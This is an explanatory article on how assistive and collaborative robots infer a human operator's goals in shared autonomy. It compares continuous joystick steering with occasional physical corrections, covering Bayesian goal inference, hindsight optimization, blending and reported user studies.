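# How robots infer what a person wants in shared autonomy: occasional corrections compared with continuous control

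## What is shared autonomy, and what must the robot work out?

In shared autonomy, a person and an automatic controller both influence what one robot does. The robot may be an arm that helps someone eat, a machine that places parts on a bench, or a small aircraft. The person usually knows what the job is, and the robot does not. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a paper on flying a quadrotor jointly with a human pilot, defines shared autonomy as combining user input with semi-autonomous control to achieve a common goal that is often unknown beforehand. The robot therefore has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour. How it should do so depends a good deal on whether the person steers all the time or steps in only when something goes wrong.

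Shared autonomy lies between two simpler arrangements. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's motion remotely in real time. In full autonomy, the robot does its job without direct human intervention. ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines both in its draft vocabulary for robotics. It also defines a "semi-autonomous mode" in which a task program and a person's manual inputs determine the motion at the same time. Either can override the other, as when a person steers away from the programmed path or the program blocks a command that would end in a collision.

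Researchers use the term more loosely than the standard suggests. In *Beyond Cybathlon*, Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot with an arm, designed for people who use wheelchairs. They call its control "shared autonomy", even though the operator and the software never drive the robot at the same time.

When both do act at once, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review of the field, give the usual formula:

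u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Each u is a command, such as a velocity, and α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested three rules for setting α on a real arm. The robot's share of the motion came from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Thirteen people stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. The model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, and the people driving by gamepad without help succeeded in 34.5%. The best shared version reached 77.4%, with the person active about 44% of the time. Under its crude rule, any touch of the stick gave the person full control, and letting go returned control to the model. The size of the gain depends on who is driving, though. An expert working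 in the same room as the arm, on three other tasks, succeeded every time by teleoperation alone.

None of the three rules involves inferring what the person wants, but doing so could help avoid some failures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when the model is confidently wrong, and that an average of two sensible plans can be worse than either. For example, if the model is moving an object left around an obstacle and the person wants to go right, the blend may carry the object into the obstacle. A controller with a decent estimate of where the person was headed could have steered right too.

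### Steering and correcting

A person with little movement in the arms and hands might use a joystick to make a robot arm pick up a glass. The operator (the person who steers or supervises the robot) moves the gripper with repeated pushes of the stick. This is slow because a joystick has two axes, while a gripper has to move in three directions, turn about three axes, and open and close, so the operator has to keep switching what the stick controls. Scheidemann and colleagues built a robot with nine degrees of freedom, and its operator controls all of them by mouth, using a two-axis stick and a few channels for blowing and sucking. An automatic controller can do part of this work by adding its own motion to every command, towards whatever the operator seems to be reaching for. Shared autonomy in which the operator gives input throughout the task is called *continuous co-control*.

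*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) includes a study of this kind of task. Able-bodied participants used a joystick to feed themselves with a robot arm under direct control, two kinds of shared autonomy, and full autonomy. They used the joystick less with each increase in autonomy, but more autonomy also made them feel less in control. On average, they ranked direct control above both full autonomy and the weaker kind of sharing, although that difference was not statistically significant. Reducing people's effort doesn't seem to guarantee that they will like a system more. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, a man with quadriplegia finished faster with shared control on the real arm and succeeded equally often, but he still preferred to control it himself. He was a very experienced teleoperator, so his preference may not carry over to beginners.

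Suppose a worker is watching a robot arm place parts in a tray by itself. Most of the time the worker does nothing, but when the arm heads for the wrong slot or swings a part too close to a fixture, the worker pushes the arm by hand. That push is a *correction*, input an operator gives to change the motion of a robot that is otherwise acting by itself. An *intervention* is the act of stepping in, whether to correct the robot, take it over or stop it, and *silence* is a period without any input. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) says that people intervene because they believe the robot is failing or will fail, and that they then change its motion so that it succeeds.

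Conventional controllers learn nothing from such a push. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that a robot may resist the hand, go limp under it, or give way like a spring. In all three cases the arm returns to its old plan once the person lets go, because the controller treats the force as a disturbance, like an accidental bump. The worker then has to push again for the next part. Losey and colleagues propose treating the push as information, because if someone takes the trouble to move the arm, the plan was probably wrong, and so was whatever produced it.

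The two arrangements can occur within one task. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language-action model moves the arm towards an object by itself. When a detector finds that a grasp or release is near, the system asks the user to take the joystick, and for a while the user's commands and the model jointly shape the motion. The user can also step in at any other time. People also change roles unprompted. One participant in the experiments of *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* began by steering and gradually shifted to only correcting. "Steering" and "correcting" therefore describe stretches of an interaction better than they describe types of machine.

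### Goals and objectives

In the simplest case, the robot must work out the operator's *goal*, the end state they want, such as a particular cup being grasped. On a table with five objects there are perhaps five goals, and the robot must pick from this short list.

Often the end state is only part of it. In an example from Losey and colleagues, an arm carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table. Everybody agrees where the mug should end up. But the arm may tilt the mug so that coffee spills, or carry it higher above the table than the person likes. An *objective* covers all of this: the operator's full preferences about the task, including how the robot does it. The usual way to write one down is to list measurable features of the motion (the tilt of the mug, its height above the table) and give each a weight:

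reward = θ₁ · φ₁ + θ₂ · φ₂ + … − λ · (human effort)²

The φ's are the features and the θ's are their weights, which only the person knows. The last term accounts for people preferring not to push at all, and the positive constant λ sets how much their effort counts. Two people with the same goal may differ in every weight, and one person's weights may change from day to day. Inferring an objective is therefore harder than inferring a goal, because the weights can take any value instead of coming from a short list.

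### Belief, and how evidence changes it

A robot that does not know the goal can still hold a probability for each candidate. This set of probabilities is its *belief*. When the operator does something, the robot updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(g) = P(u | x, g) · b(g) / Σ P(u | x, g′) · b(g′)

Here g is a goal, x is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, u is what the operator just did, and the sum runs over all candidate goals g′. The robot multiplies the old probability of each goal by how likely the operator's behaviour would be if that were the goal, then rescales the results so they add up to one. A goal becomes more probable when the observed behaviour is more likely under that goal than under the others.

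P(u | x, g) is the *observation model*, which gives the probability of each possible behaviour for each goal or objective. What the robot learns depends almost entirely on this model, because Bayes' rule itself is only arithmetic. If a designer assumes that pushes on the arm are random bumps, equally likely whatever the person wants, the probability of every goal is multiplied by the same number and the robot's belief does not change. The robot then acts like the conventional controller and goes back to its old plan. To learn from the person, a robot needs a model of how people's goals affect their actions.

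The most common account is the *noisily rational model*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an action is how well things will turn out, by the person's own standards, if the person takes it and things proceed sensibly afterwards. Dividing the expression by its sum over all the options gives a probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call these options the choice set and warn that it is often implicit. Someone who switches a robot off was choosing between switching it off and leaving it alone, but nobody listed those options for them, so the designer has to guess what they were and may guess wrong.

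The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose there are two actions, and one is worth one unit more than the other. With β = 0, the person picks at random. With β = 1, the better action is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, so the person takes it about 73% of the time. With β = 5, it is about 148 times as likely, and the person picks the worse action less than 1% of the time. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking anything but the best options approaches zero.

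β sets how strongly the robot treats a person's actions as evidence of what they want. When β is high, the robot assumes the person is a near-perfect operator, so even a small movement of the stick is strong evidence. The robot draws conclusions more slowly as β falls, and at zero it learns nothing. The effect of β also depends on the unit of value, because the formula uses only the product of β and value, so doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β.

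Jeon and colleagues note that this model of human behavior is widespread in psychology, economics and AI, and they offer a derivation. It assumes a person who settles for good enough, so that their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the exponential one has the greatest entropy, meaning that it builds in the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. The derivation is a reason to use the formula when one knows nothing else about the person, but it is not evidence that tired people with awkward joysticks make errors of this shape.

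### A decision problem with a hidden part

Besides inferring what the person wants, the robot has to move while it is still unsure. The standard framework for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step of a Markov decision process, the robot takes an action, the state changes in a way that depends only on the present state and the action, and some reward or cost follows. "Partially observable" means that the robot cannot see all of the state and has to act on its belief about the rest.

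*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) puts shared autonomy in this form by treating the person's goal as the hidden part of the state. The robot can measure its own joint positions, but it has to infer which cup the person wants from their inputs. Losey and colleagues treat the whole objective as hidden, represented by its weights θ, rather than just the goal. In their version, a person's hand on the arm both gives the robot information about the objective and physically moves the arm.

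An exact solution would give the robot the best action for every possible belief, including when to hedge between two goals and when to commit to one. Computing this in real time is infeasible for a physical arm, so both groups use approximations, mainly hindsight optimization, which chooses actions as if all uncertainty will vanish at the next step.

The calculations in later sections use a simple example. A robot arm stands midway between a cup on its left and a bowl on its right. The operator wants one of them, and the robot has no information about which, so its belief starts at 0.5 for each. The operator can nudge the arm left or right, or do nothing. In the steering version, the operator gives continuous input with a joystick. In the correcting version, the arm starts moving towards one of the objects by itself, and the operator watches and may push it.

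The robot needs a different observation model in each version to interpret the same nudge to the left. Models of steering assume that the operator acts towards the goal at every moment, so an operator who wants the cup pushes left because the cup is on the left. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* assumes that the probability of an input depends on the state and the goal, P(u | x, g), and that the user pursues one fixed goal without modelling what the robot will do.

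A correcting operator responds to what the robot is doing. The observation model of Losey and colleagues accordingly has one more ingredient, the robot's own action u_r:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ)

Here u_h is the person's push, and the model scores it by the motion that results from adding it to the robot's action. A push to the left may be an attempt to turn the arm round if it is moving right, but if the arm is already on its way to the cup, the same push needs another explanation, perhaps that the path runs too close to something. An operator who is content with the arm's course has no reason to push, so the absence of a push may also be evidence of what they want.

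Some recent evidence supports this picture of correction. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three manipulation tasks, and took over when they saw fit. The robot had been making less progress just before they took over than at other times, which suggests that they were reacting to a robot that had stalled. The study was small and done in simulation, but a model that left out the robot's behaviour could not represent what prompted those interventions.

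## How does a robot infer a goal from continuous control?

An operator who steers all the time gives the robot a steady stream of evidence, but the robot needs an observation model for joystick inputs to use it. Javdani and colleagues take theirs from *maximum entropy inverse optimal control*. Inverse optimal control infers from a person's behaviour which cost function they seem to be minimising, whereas ordinary optimal control computes the behaviour that minimises a given cost function.

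### From costs to probabilities

Suppose that every goal g comes with a cost C_g(x, u) for giving input u in state x, and that a whole sequence ξ of states and inputs costs the sum of its steps. The model makes expensive sequences exponentially less likely:

P(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−C_g(ξ))

This is the noisily rational model applied to whole sequences. Low cost takes the place of high value, and β is absorbed into the unit of cost. Brian Ziebart, who developed the method with colleagues, showed that this model minimises the worst-case prediction loss.

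The robot sees one input at a time, and the probability of a single input depends on everything the operator might do afterwards. A recursion that runs backwards from the end of the task takes care of this:

Q_g(x, u) = C_g(x, u) + V_g(x′)

V_g(x) = −log Σ exp(−Q_g(x, u))

P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

Here x′ is the state the input u leads to, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. Q_g is the cost of giving input u now and steering reasonably well from then on. V_g is a "soft minimum", slightly below the cost of the best input.

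Suppose the arm is midway between the cup on the left and the bowl on the right. If the operator wants the cup, a push to the left has a total cost of 1, and a push to the right has a total cost of 2.39 because the operator would have to undo it later. The soft minimum of these two costs is 0.78, so P(left | cup) = exp(0.78 − 1) = 0.8 and P(right | cup) = 0.2. If the operator wants the bowl, the two costs swap, so P(left | bowl) = 0.2.

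On a real arm, positions and inputs vary continuously, and the sum takes too long to compute during control. Javdani and colleagues therefore use an approximation from Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, which replaces the soft minimum with the ordinary minimum. The exponent V − Q then measures how much worse an input is than the best input for that goal. If an input falls equally short of the best one for every goal, it doesn't change the robot's estimate of which goal the person wants.

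Javdani and colleagues wrote their cost function by hand, although the theory also allows a designer to learn it from demonstrations. The cost is constant while the gripper is farther than a distance δ from its target, and within δ it decreases in proportion to the distance. This reflects their observation that people move quickly and steadily towards a distant goal, then slow down to line up the hand. They call the function a baseline, and it ignores obstacles. An operator who steers wide around a bottle to reach a cup would therefore briefly appear to want something else.

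There may also be several ways to reach a single goal. In the paper's illustrations, a ball has 16 possible grasp poses. The robot uses the lowest cost among these poses to decide how to help. It uses the soft minimum of all 16 costs to interpret the operator's inputs, since the operator might have any of the poses in mind.

### Adding up the inputs

Over a stretch of steering, the likelihood of a goal is the product of the probabilities of the separate inputs, and Bayes' rule turns this into a belief:

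b(g) ∝ b₀(g) · P(u₁ | x₁, g) · P(u₂ | x₂, g) · …

In the example, one push to the left multiplies the cup's probability of 0.5 by 0.8 and the bowl's 0.5 by 0.2, giving 0.40 and 0.10. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the cup a probability of 0.80, and a second push to the left raises it to 0.94. Each push to the left multiplies the odds on the cup by four, and each push to the right divides them by four, so one push in each direction leaves the probability at 0.50.

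No input also leaves the probability at 0.50, because 0.8 and 0.2 are probabilities for the direction of a push, given that there is one, and the model contains no assumption about how often operators push. With the hand-written cost, no input also leaves the probability unchanged when the gripper is far from everything, because standing still adds the same cost whatever the goal. Within δ of the cup, though, standing still has a lower cost if the goal is the cup than if it is anything else, so lingering there makes the cup more probable. A robot that works by itself while the operator watches must interpret a lack of input differently, and a later section derives how.

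Multiplying the probabilities treats every joystick reading as independent evidence. The arm in these experiments updated 50 times a second. If each reading in a one-second push favoured the cup four to one, the robot would be practically certain of the cup well before the second ended. For the whole second to favour the cup four to one, each reading must raise the odds by only about 2.8%. The designer partly controls how quickly the robot becomes confident by choosing the size of the costs.

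### Why the robot's own motion does not count

Some earlier predictors compared where a motion began with where it had reached, and ignored the inputs in between. If the gripper had moved closer to the cup without much detour, they inferred that the cup was probably the goal. This method works as long as only the operator moves the arm. Once the robot helps, the method creates a feedback loop, because the robot moves the gripper towards the goal it currently rates most likely and then treats the new position as evidence for that goal.

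Suppose an operator who wants the bowl pushes left by mistake. The robot's belief that the operator wants the cup rises to 0.80, and it starts moving left. If it covers the distance of two more pushes by itself and counts that motion as the operator's input, the odds on the cup rise from 4 to 64 and the belief to 0.98. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by including only the operator's inputs in the product. The belief then stays at 0.80 while the robot moves, and a single push to the right brings it back to 0.50.

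The robot's motion still affects the inference in one way, because each factor P(u | x, g) depends on where the arm is when the person gives the input. A push to the left is good evidence for the cup when the arm is between the two objects, but much weaker evidence when the arm is already to the left of both.

The model also assumes that operators ignore the robot's help, and this repair does not change that. An operator who wants the cup but finds the help too fast may push right to slow the arm down, and the robot will treat that push as evidence for the bowl. Participants in the grasping study reported that they had to compensate for the robot's motion. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest replacing the model with a game in which the operator and the robot respond to each other.

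### Helping before the goal is known

Robots commonly wait until one goal stands out before acting on a belief. Dragan and Srinivasa's method, *blending*, predicts the most probable goal, computes the command the robot would choose for that goal alone, and averages it with the operator's command. The robot's share of the average, α, grows with its confidence. Blending is simple and quick to compute. Several older schemes, such as automatic takeover and force fields that draw the gripper towards an object, amount to blending with a particular rule for α. But on a crowded table, the operator may have almost reached the goal before any one goal stands out, and until then the robot gives little or no help.

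*Hindsight optimization* helps with several goals at once. An exact solution of the POMDP would search for the single plan with the lowest expected cost, allowing for everything the robot might learn on the way. Hindsight optimization reverses the order. It first finds the cost of the best plan for each goal, as if the goal were known, and then averages these costs by the belief:

Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

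The robot chooses the action a with the lowest average cost. The true expected cost is at least as high as this average, because the average assumes that the robot will learn the goal at the next step and won't have to hedge between goals after that.

With the hand-written cost, every distant goal pulls on the gripper equally hard, and the robot weights each pull by its belief that the operator wants that goal. When the gripper is midway between the cup on the left and the bowl on the right, and the belief in each is 0.50, the pulls cancel and the robot adds no motion. If the belief in the cup rises to 0.80, the net pull to the left is 0.80 − 0.20, or 60% of full strength, and at 0.94 it is 88%. If the arm is farther back, so that the cup lies 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the bowl 45 degrees to the right, the sideways pulls still cancel at 0.50, but the forward pulls add up.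 The robot then advances at about 70% of full strength, even though its belief favors neither object. It adds this motion to the operator's command, so the operator can still steer.

A robot using hindsight optimization never acts just to learn the person's goal. An exact solution might move the arm to a spot where pushes toward the cup and the bowl would point in clearly different directions. Hindsight optimization assigns no value to the information gained this way, because it assumes that the robot will learn the goal at the next step anyway. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* justifies this omission by assuming that "the user provides inputs at all times", so the robot gets information without having to seek it. The paper adds that people find it frustrating when a system treats them as an oracle to be queried.

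This defence holds only if the operator keeps steering. If the operator lets go while the arm is midway between two equally probable objects, the pulls towards them cancel, the robot gets no new evidence, and it waits until the operator acts. That is tolerable for someone who expects to steer, but less so for someone who expects the robot to carry on alone. Javdani and colleagues calculated Q_g in their experiments by assuming the opposite, that the operator stops at once and the robot finishes alone. They chose this assumption because it makes Q_g easy to compute and doesn't require predicting the operator's future inputs.

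### Two experiments with joysticks

Javdani and colleagues first compared the two methods in a grasping task. Ten people with experience in robotics used one joystick for horizontal motion and another for height to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped each object once with each method, and half of them began with blending. The experimenters did not tell them how the methods worked. Both methods used the same predictor and differed only in how they helped the user.

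People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimization than with blending (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). In two pairs of trials that the paper plots, blending took roughly 14 or 15 seconds and hindsight optimization 7 or 8. Yet participants tended to prefer blending, though with ten people neither measure of preference reached statistical significance. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to use blending at 4.9 and hindsight optimization at 4.1. When asked directly which they preferred, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), they averaged 2.9. They did feel significantly more in control with blending. One participant said hindsight optimization was a little faster after some practice, but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

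Some of the people who liked the constant help changed how they steered, letting the robot make most of the movement and pushing only enough to direct it to the right object. One of them never used one of the three axes in any trial with hindsight optimization, because the robot was already moving along that axis towards all three objects. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. The light steering probably does little harm to the inference, since the few pushes come just where the goals differ, but it leaves long periods without input.

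The feeding study used a harder task and a commercially available assistive arm, the Kinova Mico. Participants used a two-axis joystick to control six degrees of freedom in three modes, and pressed a button to switch between modes. They named one of three bites of food on a plate, steered the fork above it, and held down the button. The robot then speared and served the bite. The researchers recruited 23 people aged 19 to 59 and analysed data from 22. Each did five trials with direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot picked the bite itself.

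Hindsight optimization was significantly faster than direct control and blending, and succeeded significantly more often. Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes while using it. Full autonomy was even faster but no more successful. Surprisingly, blending was not significantly faster than direct control.

The timing of the help explains much of this. Blending assisted for only 31% of the time on average, and its confidence first reached the threshold after 29.4 seconds. The hard part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start. Every bite required this, so hindsight optimization could turn the fork without knowing which bite the person wanted. One participant said that with blending, "most of the hard work was done by me".

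This time people ranked hindsight optimization significantly above blending. The harder task may explain the change, since turning a fork through three control modes is much more tedious than reaching for a block with two joysticks. But the participants also differed, with roboticists in one study and local residents in the other, so the comparison cannot show whether the task was the reason.

The 31% also partly reflects the study's version of blending, in which confidence depended on the distance to the nearest target and was zero beyond a fixed range. A version that used the robot's belief about the goal instead might have started helping earlier. The study is therefore better evidence for helping early with whatever the goals have in common than against all forms of blending.

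Hindsight optimization also had trouble when the robot's camera-based estimate of a bite's position was slightly off. The robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the participant tried to correct it. Steering changed only the robot's belief about which bite the participant wanted, so it couldn't correct the estimate of where the bite was.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

The robot can assign probability only to goals on its list. That list is easy to make when the goals are three bites of food on a plate, which a camera can find, but harder in a kitchen, where someone steering an arm might want to pour, wipe, open or put away any of a dozen things. Since 2025, several systems have used large pretrained models to generate the list.

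*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) infers the operator's goal for a two-armed robot on wheels. A vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, lists plausible pairs of a skill and an object in the scene, such as pouring into the pot. It leaves out actions that make no sense at the moment, such as putting something down when the gripper is empty. A second query gives the model a series of images and arm positions from the operator's recent steering, with the objects labelled and an arrow showing the gripper's path, and asks which pair the operator intends. Several copies of this query run in parallel while the operator keeps steering. If enough of the answers agree, the robot says its guess aloud. The operator accepts or rejects the guess with a key. If the operator accepts, the robot carries out the skill alone and then hands back control.

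A predictor that uses common sense can avoid errors made by one that relies only on geometry. If an operator moves a jar of pasta toward both a laptop and a cooking pot, and the laptop is nearer, a predictor that goes by distance picks the laptop, even though the pot is the more likely goal.

Thirteen able-bodied people did three multi-step tasks with Casper and three alternatives:

| Method | Success | Average time |
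|---|---|---|
| Casper | 88.9% | 218.5 s |
| Direct control | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Bayesian updating on distance | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| Nearest goal | 40.3% | 248.0 s |

Casper even chose the skill for the last two methods, so they only had to pick the object. Help with the wrong goal was evidently much worse than no help. Liu and colleagues also tested a Bayesian version that scored the operator's inputs with the noisily rational model. On recorded segments, it predicted about as well as the version that used distance alone, so the missing joystick data was not the main problem.

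Casper has no explicit observation model. Instead of maintaining a belief, it queries one model repeatedly and checks whether the answers agree. Removing this check increased the share of false predictions, but the answers can still agree and be wrong because they share the model's blind spots. Casper also returns to predicting first and helping afterwards, so the person must steer unaided for a while before it can guess the goal. The accuracy of its guesses levelled off only at about 100 time steps.

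*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Bayesian update but lets the list of possible goals change during the task. Javdani and colleagues assume the person has one fixed goal, so evidence accumulates without limit. In the cup-and-bowl example, ten pushes to the left raise the odds on the cup to about a million to one. An operator who then changes their mind must push right ten times to bring the odds back to even.

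The alternative is a *particle filter*, which holds a set of guesses called particles, reweights them as evidence arrives, and replaces them as the situation changes. Here each particle is a goal in words, such as "open the oven". A language model proposes goals from a description of the scene and a record of what the operator has already done or rejected. It makes many proposals in parallel, and the system stops reading them once the goals proposed only a single time make up no more than 5% of all proposals, for example one in twenty. It discards those and weights each remaining goal by how often the model proposed it. The operator's inputs then change the weights through this observation model:

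P(u | x, g) ∝ exp(β · (cos(u, a_g) + 1))

Here a_g is the motion the robot would make if g were the goal. The cosine is 1 when the operator pushes in exactly that direction and −1 when they push in the opposite direction. With the cup and the bowl on opposite sides, β = 0.69 reproduces the four-to-one odds. Fu and colleagues also cap every weight at 0.95. If the cup's weight is at the cap, two pushes to the right lower it to 0.54 and a third lowers it to 0.23, so the bowl becomes the more likely goal after three pushes, however long the operator has been steering left.

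The robot gives no help when the operator's input points away from the motions for all the proposed goals. Otherwise, it starts helping once a goal's weight passes 0.8. Its share of control, α, is then only 0.1, so the operator can still overrule it.

Twelve people did tabletop tasks with this particle filter system, direct control, Casper and the SAPS method of Zhou and colleagues, and eleven liked the particle filter best. Participants were no faster or more successful with it than with direct control, but they spent less of the time steering. They complained that Casper "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". This fits poorly with the results of Liu and colleagues, but Fu and colleagues ran Casper on a different language model, which may have made it perform worse. In a scene that was new to the system, success with the particle filter reached 100% on the third attempt, after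 the system had written new skills from the operator's motions. However, participants repeated that scene only with the particle filter, so some of the improvement may come from their own practice.

### Looking as well as steering

People usually look at a thing before they reach for it. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use an eye tracker to turn this into evidence:

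new b(g) ∝ b(g) · P(motion | g) · P(gaze | g)

The robot counts a look only if the eye turns more slowly than 30 degrees a second for at least a tenth of a second. If a look at the cup were as strong evidence as a push towards it, one of each would raise the robot's belief that the cup is the goal from 0.50 to 0.94. The formula treats looks and pushes as independent given the goal, which is doubtful. An operator who steers around a bottle probably looks at it too, so the robot would count the same detour twice as evidence.

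The belief feeds a *model predictive controller*, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, and then plans again. Leaving out the term for the gripper's orientation, which the experiment did not use, the cost it minimises at each step is:

Ĥ · (squared distance from the operator's command) + (1 − Ĥ) · Σ b(g) · (squared distance from goal g)

Ĥ is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty scaled to be 1 when all goals are equally probable and 0 when the robot is sure. In the two-object example, the robot's side of the formula has a weight of 0 at a belief of 0.50, 0.28 at 0.80, and 0.68 at 0.94. Like hindsight optimization, this controller averages over all the goals. But it follows only the operator while the belief is even, so it could not have turned the fork in the feeding study before the belief favored some bites over others.

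Twenty people used a game controller to pick items out of a tote, with six candidate goals. They averaged 4.40 seconds per item, compared with 11.22 and 24.70 seconds with two other predictive controllers, and their joystick input fell by at least 60%. The slowest controller weighted all the objects by distance and tended to pull the gripper towards a neighbouring object instead of the target. The second-slowest knew the target in advance but did not help the operator steer until the gripper came near it.

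A controller that had to infer the goal thus outperformed one that was given it in advance, apparently because it began to help sooner. It reached 90% confidence after 2.60 seconds on average. People rated the two about equally, including for the feeling of control (5.65 and 5.80 out of 7). Genua and colleagues have not yet tested their controller without the eye tracker, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from gaze.

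### Finding the candidates by camera

The tote still had a fixed set of goals. *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes GUIDER, a system for an arm on a mobile base that needs no such list. While the operator drives, GUIDER projects the base's velocity 5, 10 and 30 seconds ahead on a map and raises the probability of places near that path that seem to contain objects. On arrival, the arm scans the scene for about 35 seconds. Image-processing networks pick out visually prominent objects, and geometric tests check whether the gripper, which opens to 85 millimetres, could hold them. Each object gets a starting score.

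After that, the score of each object follows the motion of the gripper. For an object that the gripper is approaching slowly, the change per second is roughly

0.08 / (d + 0.1) − 0.8 · (d + 0.1)

where d is the remaining gap in metres. At 5 centimetres the object gains about 0.41 a second, at 40 centimetres it loses 0.24, and the balance tips at about 22. When the gripper is not approaching, GUIDER cuts the first term by 70% and raises the second by half. A pause is therefore not neutral, as it is for Javdani and colleagues. Everything more than about 4 centimetres away loses score, and the farthest objects lose it fastest. Nor are the scores a belief in the strict sense, because they need not add up to one and the constants come from manual tuning.

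Five people each did five tasks in simulation without any assistance, and Contreras and colleagues ran GUIDER and two other predictors on the recordings. While people were driving, GUIDER's prediction, once correct, stayed correct for a median of 100% of the remaining time, compared with 87% for a Bayesian predictor that had the list of regions (p = 0.006). For the arm, the overall median was 100% for both GUIDER and the predictor it was compared with.

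The most striking result comes from a task in which participants tried to grasp a coffee can too wide for the gripper, and were then told to take a piece of fruit instead. GUIDER's prediction settled on the fruit 23.6 seconds before the grasp, compared with 7.8 seconds for the other method. With five participants, the statistical test could not have reached the usual 5% level in a two-sided comparison, whatever the data. GUIDER also ranked the fruit first from the start because the can would not fit, even though participants had been told to grasp the can at that stage. Its early prediction drew on useful information about what the gripper could hold, but may not show that it had inferred what the person was trying to do.

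*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with recordings from a real robot arm. One operator, watching through cameras, made tea, fetched medicine and packed belongings in 20 separate steps. GUIDER's candidates always included the right object, and it settled on that object after 3.7 seconds on average, 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. The lead was long partly because the operator worked slowly, taking between 23 and 96 seconds to reach a first grasp. GUIDER had the most difficulty with small, similar objects close together. In one step with tea bags, its prediction was correct for only 67% of the remaining time.

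Neither GUIDER study used live assistance, so the operator caused every movement of the gripper and each movement could count as evidence of the operator's goal. With live assistance, GUIDER would have to separate the operator's commands from its own contribution. Otherwise, when it moved the gripper to an object, it would become more confident that the operator wanted that object.

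## What does the content of a correction reveal?

In continuous co-control, the operator supplies a motion and the robot scores it against each goal. A push on an arm that is moving by itself is harder to interpret because it usually changes several things about the robot's planned motion at once. To learn from the push, the robot has to estimate which path the person would have preferred, then work out which differences between that path and its own plan matter to the person.

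### From a push to a path

Most robots built for physical contact do neither. They use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a point moving along the planned path:

force = K · (planned position − actual position) + B · (planned velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness of the spring and B is the strength of the damper. If K is 200 newtons per metre, a steady push of 20 newtons holds the arm 10 centimetres off its path. The planned position stays the same, so the arm returns to it when the person lets go.

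In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2017) let the push change the plan as well. Their method bends the next stretch of the path in the direction of the push, then rejoins the original path after a fixed time. Many bends would fit the same push, so they choose the one that best balances yielding to the person's force against keeping the change smooth, because human reaching movements are smooth. The bent stretch must match the old path in position and velocity at both ends so that the person never feels a sudden jump in force. In their experiments with a haptic device, a handle that pushes back on the hand, people used less force and performed better than with impedance control alone.

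Losey and colleagues use such a bend to estimate the path the person would have preferred:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μ · A⁻¹ · U_h

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned path, written as a list of waypoints, and ξ_h is the *intended path*. U_h contains the push at the current waypoint and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push to the neighbouring waypoints, and μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. In the experiments, A keeps the changes in velocity along the path as small as possible while the two ends stay fixed. On a path with five waypoints, a push that lowers the middle one by 10 centimetres also lowers the second and fourth by 5 centimetres each. The intended path is a guess, since the person moved the arm at only one point.

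The robot could adopt the intended path as its new plan, or use that path to learn what the person wants. Losey and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of a robot carrying coffee over a laptop, with a simulated person who guided the robot back whenever it strayed too far from the path they wanted. When the robot adopted the intended path, each push corrected only a nearby stretch. When it instead used the intended paths to learn that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop, it replanned the whole route and avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. A learned objective also applies to places the person has not yet corrected. If a push moves the robot away from one obstacle, the robot can give the next obstacle more room too.

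### From a path to an objective

For a given set of feature weights θ, the observation model gives a push u_h this probability when the robot's own action is u_r:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)) / ∫ exp(Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ)) dũ

Q is the value of the combined motion, assuming the robot does everything right from then on. The integral runs over all the pushes ũ the person could have given. This is the noisily rational model again, with β absorbed into the unit of value. The robot's action already supplies most of the motion, so the best push adds only what that action lacks.

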